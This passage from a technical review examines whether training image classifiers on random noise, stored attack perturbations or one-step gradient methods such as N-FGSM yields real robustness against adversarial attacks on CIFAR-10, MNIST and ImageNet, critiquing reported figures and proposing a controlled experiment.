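The networks trained with one constant perturbation per image allow a fairer comparison. Their accuracy under PGD-20 was 16.13%, between the 8.19% for variable uniform noise alone and the 19.71% for variable uniform noise with the originals. Chernyak and colleagues describe their training set as the original images together with the noisy ones, so 19.71% is the closer match. The difference of 3.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.96 across the constant-noise networks. Keeping the perturbations fixed therefore has no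 clear advantage when the number of noisy copies per epoch is equal. There is no control network that trains on ten fresh perturbations of each image in every epoch.

Using ten fixed perturbations may have an effect of its own. A network can memorise a fixed set of 500,000 images and become extremely confident on all of them, which is harder with fresh noise. If that happens, some of the measured robustness could be due to gradient masking. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack, as Croce and Hein did, would check for this with little extra compute.

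As further evidence, Chernyak and colleagues report that the loss around test images is flatter after constant-noise training. They added ten random perturbations of up to ±16/255 to each CIFAR-10 test image and compared the average loss with the loss on the clean image. The average difference was 0.036 for their network and 0.6 for an ordinary one. This shows that the network tolerates the kind of noise it trained on. A network trained on variable noise would probably pass the same test, but PGD-100 reduced the accuracy of three such networks to below 5% in the paper's results.

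### How far to trust the robust accuracies

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 52.22% after 7 PGD steps to 46.41% after 20, 43.25% after 40 and 40.76% after 100. Each doubling of the number of steps lowers accuracy by 3.8 points between 7 and 20 steps, 3.2 points between 20 and 40, and 1.9 points between 40 and 100. The decline slows but has not stopped by 100 steps, so a longer attack, or one with several random starts, would probably reduce accuracy to below 40%.

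The five networks' accuracies also vary more as the attack gets stronger. Their standard deviation is 0.51 points on clean images, 2.66 under FGSM and 11.16 under PGD-100. The networks share an architecture and a noise distribution, so one can't predict a particular network's robustness from the training method. The best of the five reached 51.92% under PGD-100. If that figure is right, the standard deviation implies that at least one of the others was below 30%.

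Chernyak and colleagues take the best network as a sign that selecting a good sample of perturbations is important. But they identified that network by its accuracy under PGD-100 and then reported the same figure as its result, so some of its lead may be luck. They also don't show that the perturbations caused the difference, since random initial weights and the order of the training images could have contributed. Training several networks on one set of perturbations would separate these causes.

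They claim greater robustness than standard adversarial training, but this claim depends on their best network. Their networks averaged 46.41% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.8% for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues at the same ε. A difference of 0.6 points means little with a standard deviation of 8, so the two methods perform about equally on average under this attack.

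The evaluation concentrates on FGSM and PGD. Accuracy is usually lower under AutoAttack, even for networks trained on attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a one-step adversarial training method on the same wide residual architecture and found 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. If constant-noise networks also lost nine points, their average would be about 32%, and they could lose more because their accuracy under PGD was still falling. In the same tests, N-FGSM, which needs just one extra gradient computation per update, had 41.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, although its clean accuracy was only 74.73%.

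Transfer attacks give no sign of masking on CIFAR-10. Chernyak and colleagues attacked each of their networks with PGD-100 perturbations from the other four. Accuracy was 65.23%, well above the 40.76% under white-box attack. Perturbations from an ordinary network left accuracy at 88.20%, and those from an adversarially trained network left it at 73.94%. White-box attacks were also stronger than transfer attacks on SVHN, where accuracy stayed at 67.80% as the attack went from 20 to 100 steps. The SVHN result is therefore the most convincing of the three, though it too lacks a test with a different kind of attack.

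MNIST is the least convincing. The networks with ten uniform perturbations had these accuracies at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.49% | – |
| FGSM | 98.89% | 98.85% |
| PGD-100 | 99.49% | 98.40% |

Accuracy under 100 steps of white-box PGD equals clean accuracy to two decimal places, with the same standard deviation of 0.02, so the attack had no measurable effect. A single step of FGSM lowered accuracy more, as did PGD perturbations computed on other networks. Both comparisons are signs of gradient masking. The transfer attacks show that the epsilon ball contains harmful perturbations for at least 1% of the images.

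The PGD attack may be part of the problem. Chernyak and colleagues give its step size on MNIST as 1/255, so a pixel that starts at its original value needs 77 steps to reach the bound of 0.3. It gets there within 100 steps only if at most 11 of them go the wrong way. However, PGD did work on networks with one constant perturbation per image, reducing accuracy to 50.59%, compared with 69.83% under FGSM. It became weaker than FGSM only when the number of perturbations rose to ten, which suggests that the extra perturbations changed the gradients as well as any real robustness.

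The MNIST results are also hard to reconcile with those of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose network misclassified 90.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 after training on uniform noise. Here a network with ten constant perturbations misclassified about 1% at a larger ε. The architectures differed, and Ford and colleagues explain robustness on MNIST by a network's ability to learn to threshold the pixels, which would allow noise training to help on this dataset in particular. Thresholding would also flatten the gradients, so a network could be fairly robust and still have masked gradients. Testing with the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, could show how robust these networks really are.

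Several figures in the paper are inconsistent with each other:

- The two networks trained on variable uniform noise, with and without the originals, have identical accuracies under PGD-40 and PGD-100. For the network with originals, this means a fall of 14 points between 20 and 40 steps, while no other CIFAR-10 network in the paper loses more than 5.3. Someone probably copied the figures from one row to the other. The true accuracy under PGD-100 could be well above 4.23%, which would narrow the gap between constant and variable noise.
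- One table gives the best CIFAR-10 network 58.93% under PGD-7 and 55.51% under PGD-20. Another gives the same two numbers for PGD-20 and PGD-40.
- The best network's accuracies under FGSM and PGD-100, 66.75% and 51.92%, equal the mean plus one standard deviation to the last digit. This may be a coincidence or another slip.
- On SVHN, the average with ten perturbations falls by 1.8 points between 10 and 20 steps, while the best network falls by 0.02 and the standard deviation stays the same. The 10-step average may be a misprint.

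None of these errors changes the main CIFAR-10 averages, which agree between tables to within 0.01 points, but they make the finer comparisons unreliable.

### Uniform against Gaussian noise

Chernyak and colleagues also compared uniform with Gaussian noise on MNIST. With ten constant perturbations per image, white-box accuracy under FGSM was 98.89% for uniform noise and 89.99% for Gaussian noise. Under PGD-100, it was 99.49% for uniform noise and 95.91% for Gaussian noise. The uniform distribution, which is bounded and flat, may therefore be better for training.

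But the two distributions differ in strength as well as shape. The uniform noise ranged from −0.3 to 0.3, so its standard deviation was 0.3/√3 ≈ 0.17. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.30 and therefore three times the variance, and for small noise the variance matters far more than the distribution's shape. About a third of the Gaussian changes also exceeded 0.3 in size, the attack's maximum. A fair comparison would pair the uniform noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.17, or the Gaussian noise with uniform noise up to ±0.52. The experiment may show only that the Gaussian noise was too strong, just as ±32/255 was on CIFAR-10. The comparison of variable uniform and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 has the same flaw.

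Sutton and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids it. They trained their two-class CIFAR-10 networks by adding fresh noise to every image, drawn either from a cube, in which each pixel value changes independently by up to ±a, or from an ℓ2 ball of radius b. They chose a and b in pairs so that the two kinds of noise had about the same average length. The change to a single pixel value is uniformly distributed under noise from the cube and nearly Gaussian under noise from the ball, because the number of dimensions is so high. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing uniform and Gaussian noise at equal variance.

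As before, the attack moved each correctly classified image along its gradient, up to an ℓ2 length of 5. The table shows test results averaged over nine pairs of classes.

| Training noise | Accuracy | Correct images that the attack changed | Average length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Cube, a = 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Ball, b = 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
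| Cube, a = 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Ball, b = 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| Cube, a = 1 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |
| Ball, b = 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

The shape of the noise made almost no difference. At equal length, cube noise and ball noise differed by at most 0.6 points in average accuracy and 1.3 points in the share of images that the attack changed. The differences were larger for individual class pairs. For horses against ships, for example, the attack changed 85.1% of images after training with the weakest cube noise and 95.0% after training with the weakest ball noise. These differences go in both directions and are probably due to chance variation between training runs.

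No kind of noise reduced the share of images whose classification the attack could change. Sutton and colleagues conclude that even large random perturbations do not make networks significantly less susceptible to attack, but do greatly reduce their accuracy. Successful attacks became longer as the training noise became stronger, but the researchers warn that this may be misleading. A less accurate network misclassifies many of the images near its decision boundary, and the average length excludes these images.

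In Sutton and colleagues' averages, networks trained on the weakest noise needed much shorter attacks than networks trained without noise (0.51 against 0.91), although their accuracy was nearly the same. The paper does not discuss this difference. It could mean that weak noise moved the decision boundary closer to the images. But this attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary, and noise training may instead have reduced the overestimate by smoothing the loss, so that the gradient at the image pointed more directly at the boundary. In that case, the boundary may not have moved, or may even have moved farther away. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moved errors farther away, which favours the second explanation, but only a stronger attack on Sutton and colleagues' networks could show which is correct.

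The noise in this experiment is much stronger than in the one by Chernyak and colleagues. Even a = 0.1 is about 25/255, and a = 1 can turn any pixel from black to white. The networks were small, and each decided between only two classes. This experiment is therefore not a replication, but it contradicts the idea that fresh noise only needs to be stronger to work.

### Other tests of noise-trained networks

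Independent replications of the constant-noise result are hard to find. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test, in *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, for a competition in which teams could change the training images but not the network or the loss. They added noise to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once and trained on the result, so each image had one constant perturbation. Their Gaussian noise had a variance of 0.005. Its standard deviation, 0.071, is about twice that of uniform noise of ±16/255. They also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, at a ratio of 40%.

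The competition's test set contained clean images, 18 types of corrupted images, and adversarial images that the organisers computed in advance using groups of other networks. An 18-layer residual network had the following accuracies.

| Training images | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2% | 63.5% | 37.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.9% | 69.7% | 64.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 96.4% | 71.6% | 54.1% |

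A wide residual network gave similar results. Gaussian noise raised accuracy on adversarial images by 27 points, but these were transfer attacks, which noise-trained networks can resist far better than white-box attacks. In tests by Chernyak and colleagues, the same noise-trained networks had 88.20% accuracy under PGD-100 perturbations generated from an ordinary network and 40.76% under perturbations generated from the noise-trained networks themselves. The results from Liu and colleagues therefore confirm that constant noise helps against attackers who can't see the network, but don't show how well it works against white-box attacks.

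Their results, like those of Chernyak and colleagues, also show that fixed noise lowers clean accuracy more than variable noise does. Fixed Gaussian noise lowered it by about five points, and Chernyak and colleagues' single fixed uniform perturbation per image lowered it by nearly six, while variable noise of comparable strength lowered it by less than one point. A network that sees the same noisy copy hundreds of times may learn to recognise the noise pattern instead of the object.

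Work since 2025 mostly treats noise as a baseline or tests it without attacks. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (January 2026) did not test attacks. It replaced varying shares of the CIFAR-10 training images with copies that had Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Making just 5% of the training images noisy substantially reduced the loss on noisy test images. The strongest noise gave worse results on both clean and noisy test images. Networks therefore learn to tolerate noise easily, so this tolerance is a poor guide to whether they would withstand an attack.

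*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 229 networks on seven datasets with four common attacks. Some of the networks were trained on uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, and the benchmark groups them with networks trained on other randomly sampled perturbations. Networks in this group keep high clean accuracy but are less robust to attacks than adversarially trained ones. This is what the first-order geometry predicts, and it agrees with the variable-noise results of Chernyak and colleagues rather than their constant-noise results.

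*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the input images as a baseline for a method that adds noise inside the network. The internal noise is correlated between units, and its covariance comes from a chosen kind of change to the images. Combining the two kinds of noise made networks more robust than either alone, especially against strong attacks.

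The same work compared two kinds of internal noise, one with covariance taken from Gaussian image noise and the other with covariance taken from AutoPGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD. Under AutoPGD at ε = 0.04, accuracy was 69% with the Gaussian covariance and 72% with the attack covariance. At larger ε, the Gaussian version was slightly more robust.

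## Attack-derived noise that ignores the image or the current classifier

In most tests, training on uniform or Gaussian noise gives little protection against white-box attacks. The simplest way to make the noise more like an attack is to copy only the attack's histogram. A limited literature search, which did not cover theses or shuffled perturbations, found no experiment that trains a classifier on noise drawn from a PGD histogram. It found two that use the FGSM histogram, which is easy to copy by randomly adding +ε or −ε to each pixel value.

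### Random signs on MNIST and ImageNet

In an MNIST control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training with random signs gave only slightly better protection against FGSM than training with uniform noise. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with random signs, explicitly to imitate the structure of FGSM perturbations. They trained another with noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5ε, cut off at ±ε. In their general recipe, ε varies between images up to 16/255, and perturbed copies replace half of each batch but carry only 23% of the weight in the loss.

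The table shows accuracy under FGSM. The one-step attack in the last row changes every pixel value by ε to increase the network's predicted probability for the least likely class.

| Training perturbations | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Truncated normal noise | 76.6% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 31.8% |
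| One-step attack | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

Random signs did slightly better than truncated normal noise at every ε, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. But random signs have about five times the variance, so this experiment, like the MNIST control, can't separate the effect of the histogram's shape from the effect of the noise's strength. The ImageNet differences could also be due to chance, because Kurakin and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

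Training with either kind of noise lowered accuracy under FGSM by about 2 to 5 points compared with training without noise. The noise may have made FGSM more effective without making the network more fragile. The loss of an ordinary network is rough close to the image, which weakens one-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that taking a small random step before the gradient step, with the same total ε, raised the error rate of an ordinary Inception v3 network from 69.6% to 80.0%. If training on noise smooths the loss near the image, FGSM becomes a better attack, even if the worst perturbation within ε is no more harmful than before.

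The shape of the noise distribution seems to matter little when the variance is equal. De Jorge and colleagues replaced the uniform noise in N-FGSM with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, and accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts hardly changed. However, N-FGSM adds a gradient step to the noise, so this experiment did not test noise alone.

The signs of a perturbation matter much more than its histogram, at least when attacking a trained network. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) used FGSM perturbations in which some signs were correct and the rest were random, which left the histogram unchanged. When the signs were correct for the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients, networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet misclassified about 70% of images. For a Gaussian-like gradient, those values account for 58% of ‖g‖₁, so the perturbation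 keeps 58% of FGSM's first-order effect.

### The most harmful independent noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, searched for the most harmful noise distribution instead of copying one from an attack. They trained a small generator network to turn random numbers into noise that raises a classifier's loss as much as possible at a fixed ℓ2 length. The generator processes one pixel at a time and never receives the image, so its noise is independent from pixel to pixel. It can still correlate the three colours within a pixel, and a histogram does not record this correlation.

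On an ordinary ImageNet network, the learned noise needed a median length of 16.2 to change the label, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. The near-tie between Gaussian and uniform noise is consistent with only the variance mattering, but the learned noise shows that this rule has limits. For 224 × 224 images, a length of 39 means a typical change of 0.10 per pixel value, about three times the usual ε of 8/255 and large enough that the higher-order terms of the loss can matter. The generator also has no separate limit for each pixel value, so it can concentrate its changes on a few pixels, which an ℓ∞ attack cannot do.

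Rusak and colleagues then alternated between training a classifier and a noise generator. In each batch, half of the images stayed clean, 30% received noise from the current generator and 20% from saved earlier generators. About three times per epoch, they replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch. For comparison, they trained a network on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which has the same average length as the learned noise after clipping.

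They tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and several types of noise. They also tested the networks separately under attack. The adversarially trained network in the last row comes from other researchers.

| Training | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
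| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 51.1% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

On corrupted images, Gaussian noise accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training. The learned noise added 1.7 points overall, but only 0.6 points on corruptions other than noise. Without the saved earlier generators, accuracy on these other corruptions was 46.5%, lower than with Gaussian noise. A generator with only 12 parameters, which can do little more than mix the colours of Gaussian noise, reached 46.6%, so correlated colours alone don't explain the full generator's small advantage.

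Rusak and colleagues also trained on noise "sampled randomly" from the learned densities, which may mean that they drew each pixel's noise from a learned histogram. This gave 47.3%, between the results for Gaussian noise and the full method, but they don't report how it performed under attack.

Training with the learned noise raised accuracy under attack by 1.1 points in the ℓ2 test and 0.5 points in the ℓ∞ test. Clean accuracy was also 0.4 points higher, which could account for much of the gain. The ℓ∞ attack was very weak, since its ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step between pixel values in an image file. Even so, the adversarially trained network was twice as accurate as either noise-trained network. On MNIST, at the larger ε of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 55.8% after ordinary training, 73.6% after Gaussian noise and 76.3% after learned noise.

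The learned noise had a much larger effect on tolerance of random noise. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to change a label was 74.8 for the network trained on Gaussian noise and 136.7 for the one trained on learned noise. If decision boundaries were flat, images would lie nearly twice as far from the boundary in the second network, and accuracy under the ℓ2 attack should have risen by far more than a point. This is further evidence that the link Ford and colleagues proposed between noise tolerance and nearby errors is weak.

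This result is discouraging for histogram matching. The generator is optimised to produce the most harmful independent noise of a given length, and a PGD histogram is not. If training on the generator's noise improves robustness to attacks by only one to three points over Gaussian noise, training on noise of equal length drawn from a PGD histogram is unlikely to do much better. The argument is not conclusive, because the most harmful noise isn't necessarily the most useful for training and the generator may miss the worst distribution.

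### Why stored perturbations lose their effect

Unlike independent noise, a perturbation stored from an earlier attack has a spatial pattern and is matched to its image. But the attack computed it for the classifier's weights at the time, and training changes those weights.

A linear classifier with two classes shows what can go wrong. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x + b. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct, and the loss falls as m rises. An FGSM attack on an old classifier with weights w₀ gives δ = −εy · sign(w₀). If training reuses this δ after the weights have changed to w, the margin on the perturbed image is

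m − ε w·sign(w₀)

while a fresh attack would reduce it to

m − ε‖w‖₁

The stored perturbation and a fresh attack lower the margin equally at the start, when w = w₀. Suppose that, later in training, 60% of ‖w‖₁ comes from weights that have kept their original sign and 40% from weights that have changed sign. The stored perturbation then lowers the margin by only (0.6 − 0.4)ε‖w‖₁ = 0.2ε‖w‖₁, a fifth of what a fresh attack achieves. Training on stored copies favours such sign changes because they reduce the loss on those copies, even if ‖w‖₁ stays the same and a fresh attack does as much harm as before.

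If w·sign(w₀) becomes negative, the stored perturbations even raise the margin. In this example every image of a class carries the same shift, so the classifier can learn to recognise the shift instead of the object. Kurakin and colleagues found a related effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a network trained on FGSM examples learned to predict the label from the perturbation. At ε = 8/255, it classified 85.3% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 74.9% of clean images.

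A logistic regression experiment in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) is consistent with this account. The paper trained one model on clean data plus ten sets of PGD-perturbed copies, all computed on a frozen, ordinarily trained model. It trained another on PGD perturbations computed on the current model during training, then ran new attacks on both finished models.

| Attack ε | Balanced accuracy, stored copies | Balanced accuracy, current attacks |
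|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 74.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 73.3% |
| 0.2 | 40.4% | 72.5% |

The gap of 32 points at ε = 0.2 is very large, although the data are probably not images and the figures for stored copies don't include a measure of variation between training runs. Having ten copies probably made little difference, because in a linear model an ℓ∞ attack with enough steps ends at the same corner of the box from any starting point, so the copies would be nearly identical.

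A similar failure occurs in deep networks. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) retrained a network on clean images and stored adversarial examples. The retrained network resisted about 90% of the adversarial examples it had trained on, but new ones were not difficult to produce.

How well a stored perturbation keeps its effect depends on the attack. Kurakin and colleagues compared two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training images. Both misclassified about 22% of clean images. FGSM perturbations with ε = 16/255 produced 65% errors on the network used to compute them and 52% on the other. An iterative attack towards the least likely class produced 100% and 32%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of one network. If so, perturbations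 from a strong attack like PGD may be worse candidates for storage than those from FGSM. (A network in training stays closer to its earlier self than to an independently trained network, so the effect probably fades more slowly than these figures imply.)

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples computed on an ordinary network, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples computed from its own gradients. In this case, one-step perturbations from another network were at least as harmful as those computed from the current one. Part of the reason could be gradient masking, which would weaken only the perturbations computed from the adversarially trained network.

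### Perturbations from other networks

When perturbations are stored rather than computed from the current network, the network can't reduce its training loss by spoiling the gradients that the attack uses. Tramèr and colleagues used this advantage in ensemble adversarial training. Half of the images in each batch carry one-step perturbations, and the network used to compute them alternates at random between the current one and several fixed, already trained networks. The fixed networks' perturbations could be computed once and stored. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) uses a simpler version, offline adversarial training, which computes all adversarial examples in advance on an ordinary network of the same architecture.

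The table shows error rates for Inception v3 on ImageNet at ε = 16/256. The transfer column gives the error rate under the most successful of 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Source of training perturbations | Clean | White-box, one step | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Current network | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Current and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
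| Current and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Adding two fixed networks lowered the error rate under transfer attacks by almost seven percentage points, and adding a third made little further difference. A larger network's error rate fell by a similar amount, from 34.5% to 27.0%. The larger network also came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy under attacks from other teams, who did not yet have access to it.

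The fixed networks did not help against stronger white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that error rates under iterative attacks, and under one-step attacks from a random start, were similar to those of a network trained only on its own one-step perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues measured 1.5% accuracy for that kind of network under the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 16/255.

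The one-step column is harder to interpret because the attack became more effective as masking decreased. Error rose from 26.6% to 43.3% as the share of perturbations from the current network fell from all to a quarter, but some of this increase came from the more effective attack rather than a less robust network. On an ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. This fell to 7% after training on perturbations from the current network alone, and rose to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three.

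Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a network robust to the stored attacks has a bounded error rate under a future transfer attack, if that attack is not much stronger on average. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who computes perturbations on the finished network. Their experiments used one-step perturbations and always kept the current network among the sources, so they don't show how well a deep image network would do if trained only on stored PGD perturbations.

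### Universal perturbations in training

Universal perturbations need far less storage because the same few can be applied to every image. Training on them helps only modestly. The network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained was still vulnerable to newly computed universal perturbations. Hayes and Danezis later trained a classifier together with a network that generates universal perturbations, but according to Rusak and colleagues, this only slightly increased robustness, even to universal perturbations.

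Resistance to universal perturbations also doesn't carry over to other changes in the image. Rusak and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, that other researchers had trained against universal perturbations. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 22.2%, compared with 21.1% after ordinary training. With noise corruptions excluded, its accuracy was 23.1%, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training. On foggy images, accuracy fell from 18.1% to 4.3%.

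A fixed set of universal perturbations may also become outdated faster than image-specific ones. Park and colleagues computed both kinds on one network and applied them to two independently trained networks, and the universal ones transferred much less well.

### Uniform copies against FGSM copies

To compare random with attack-generated augmentation, Casadio and colleagues added two perturbed copies of every training image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, using either uniform sampling or FGSM. They then compared the resulting networks with one trained using PGD. The data were German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Most of the networks were very small, with a single hidden layer of 100 units.

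The paper gives the robustness results only as graphs but describes the trends. Uniform-noise copies worked less well than FGSM copies, and PGD training was far better than either. Both kinds of copies left the small networks less robust than ordinary training did. In an 18-layer network, augmentation improved robustness over ordinary training, but less than the other methods did.

Clean accuracy on the traffic signs was 92.4% after ordinary training, 92.8% with uniform copies, 94.5% with FGSM copies and 83.5% with PGD training. The FGSM copies therefore acted more like ordinary extra data than like adversarial training, possibly because they were computed once. Casadio and colleagues do not specify which network supplied the gradients or when. They also do not explain how the two FGSM copies of an image differ, given that FGSM has no random component.

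The comparison confirms that even crude gradient information has some value, but it can't isolate the effect of the histogram, because FGSM copies also differ from uniform ones in their variance and their alignment with the gradient.

### An experiment that would isolate the histogram

A decisive experiment would train the same CIFAR-10 network in six ways. Three would sample the noise for each pixel independently: from a uniform distribution with radius ε, from a wider uniform distribution with the variance of PGD perturbations, and from the histogram of PGD perturbations. The other three would use stored PGD perturbations with their pixel values shuffled, the same perturbations unshuffled and added to the images they were computed for, and PGD perturbations computed against the current network. Each comparison in the table changes as little as possible.

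| Comparison | What differs | What a gain for the second method would show |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, then wider uniform noise | Variance | Stronger noise helps |
| Wider uniform noise, then PGD histogram | Shape of the histogram | Copying the shape helps |
| PGD histogram, then shuffled PGD | How perturbations vary between images | Pooling all images into one histogram loses something useful |
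| Shuffled PGD, then stored PGD | Positions of the changes | The spatial pattern or the match to the image helps |
| Stored PGD, then current PGD | Weights used to compute the attack | Keeping up with the classifier helps |

Only the second comparison tests histogram matching directly. The variances of the two kinds of noise should be matched after clipping to valid pixel values, since clipping affects each kind differently.

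One ordinarily trained network should supply the perturbations for the histogram, the shuffled copies and the stored copies. Ten random starts per image produce about 1.5 billion pixel changes, which take up 1.5 gigabytes at one byte each. The uniform and histogram methods should also use ten fixed draws per image. Otherwise, as in the comparison by Chernyak and colleagues, the effect of the noise source couldn't be separated from the effect of using fixed or varying perturbations. PGD on the current network can't use fixed perturbations, so a further run with 20 stored perturbations per image should test whether the number stored matters.

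All six methods should process the same number of perturbed images and make the same number of weight updates. Seven-step PGD on the current network then needs about eight times as much computation as the others. A second set of runs should therefore give the other five methods eight times as many updates, to show which method is best for a fixed amount of computation.

Comparing methods also requires enough training runs. Under PGD-100, Chernyak and colleagues' networks with ten constant perturbations had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. If two methods both varied that much, the difference between them would have a standard error of 7 points with five runs each. Reducing it to 1.5 points, so that a 3-point difference is two standard errors, would take about 110 runs per method. A pilot should measure the variation before the number of runs is chosen.

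AutoAttack should be the main measure of robustness, at ε = 8/255 and at smaller values such as 1/255 and 2/255. The smaller values are needed because networks trained on independent noise may have almost no accuracy left at 8/255, which would hide any difference between histograms. Transfer attacks should come from networks that supplied none of the training perturbations, as in the tests by Tramèr and colleagues. Otherwise, the network trained on stored perturbations would be tested on perturbations very similar to those in its training data.

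Shuffling destroys both the spatial pattern and the match to the image, so one extra network should train on intact PGD perturbations from other images. Several more could train on ±ε perturbations in which a chosen share of the signs follows the current gradient and the rest are random, the construction from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*. These ±ε perturbations would all have the same histogram, from purely random signs to full FGSM, so differences in robustness would show how closely training perturbations need to follow the gradient.

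## Perturbation distributions fitted to each image and the current classifier

Perturbations stored from an earlier attack lose much of their effect as the classifier's weights change. A sampler can avoid this by computing a new gradient for each perturbation. The method that needs the least computation adds random noise to the image and takes one gradient step. More elaborate methods fit a probability distribution around each image and refit it as the classifier trains. All these methods combine randomness with current gradients, so it takes careful comparisons to tell which of the two makes a network more robust.

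### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM perturbations of the current network can work for many epochs and then fail abruptly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero.

De Jorge and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and tested it with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. FGSM training at ε = 6/255 gave 56.33% accuracy under PGD at the same ε, but training and testing at 8/255 gave 0.0%. Clean accuracy was 85.58% and 86.41% respectively, so it did not reveal the failure. The ε at which accuracy under PGD collapses depends on the network. VGG-16, an older architecture, still had 44.0% accuracy at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255.

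After a collapse, the loss has a sharp peak close to the image in the direction of the FGSM perturbation, and the full step overshoots it. FGSM training uses only the loss at the end of the step, so the network can reduce its training loss without removing the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. This kind of gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet, doesn't involve vanishing gradients. In the collapsed networks, the length of the image gradient grew by several orders of magnitude.

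A simple remedy supports this account. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied each one-step perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1, so that training included points all along the step. Networks trained this way did not collapse at any ε the researchers tested.

### One gradient step from a noisy image

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed RS-FGSM, which takes one clipped gradient step from a random start, to prevent catastrophic overfitting, but the overfitting still occurs when the training ε is large enough. In the CIFAR-10 tests by de Jorge and colleagues, RS-FGSM training at ε = 8/255 gave 46.08% accuracy under PGD. When they raised the training ε to 12/255 and kept the test ε at 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.0% in all three runs.

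De Jorge and colleagues' own method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation and the gradient step as an attack on the noisy image. It therefore uses wider noise, normally of radius 2ε, and leaves out the clipping. When they restored the clipping, robust accuracy fell, and it fell further with stronger noise.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD when training and testing use the same ε. The second column gives the number of forward-and-backward passes per weight update. GradAlign adds a penalty to FGSM training to keep the gradient similar across the ε-ball.

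| Training method | Passes | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RS-FGSM | 2 | 66.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 68.3% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

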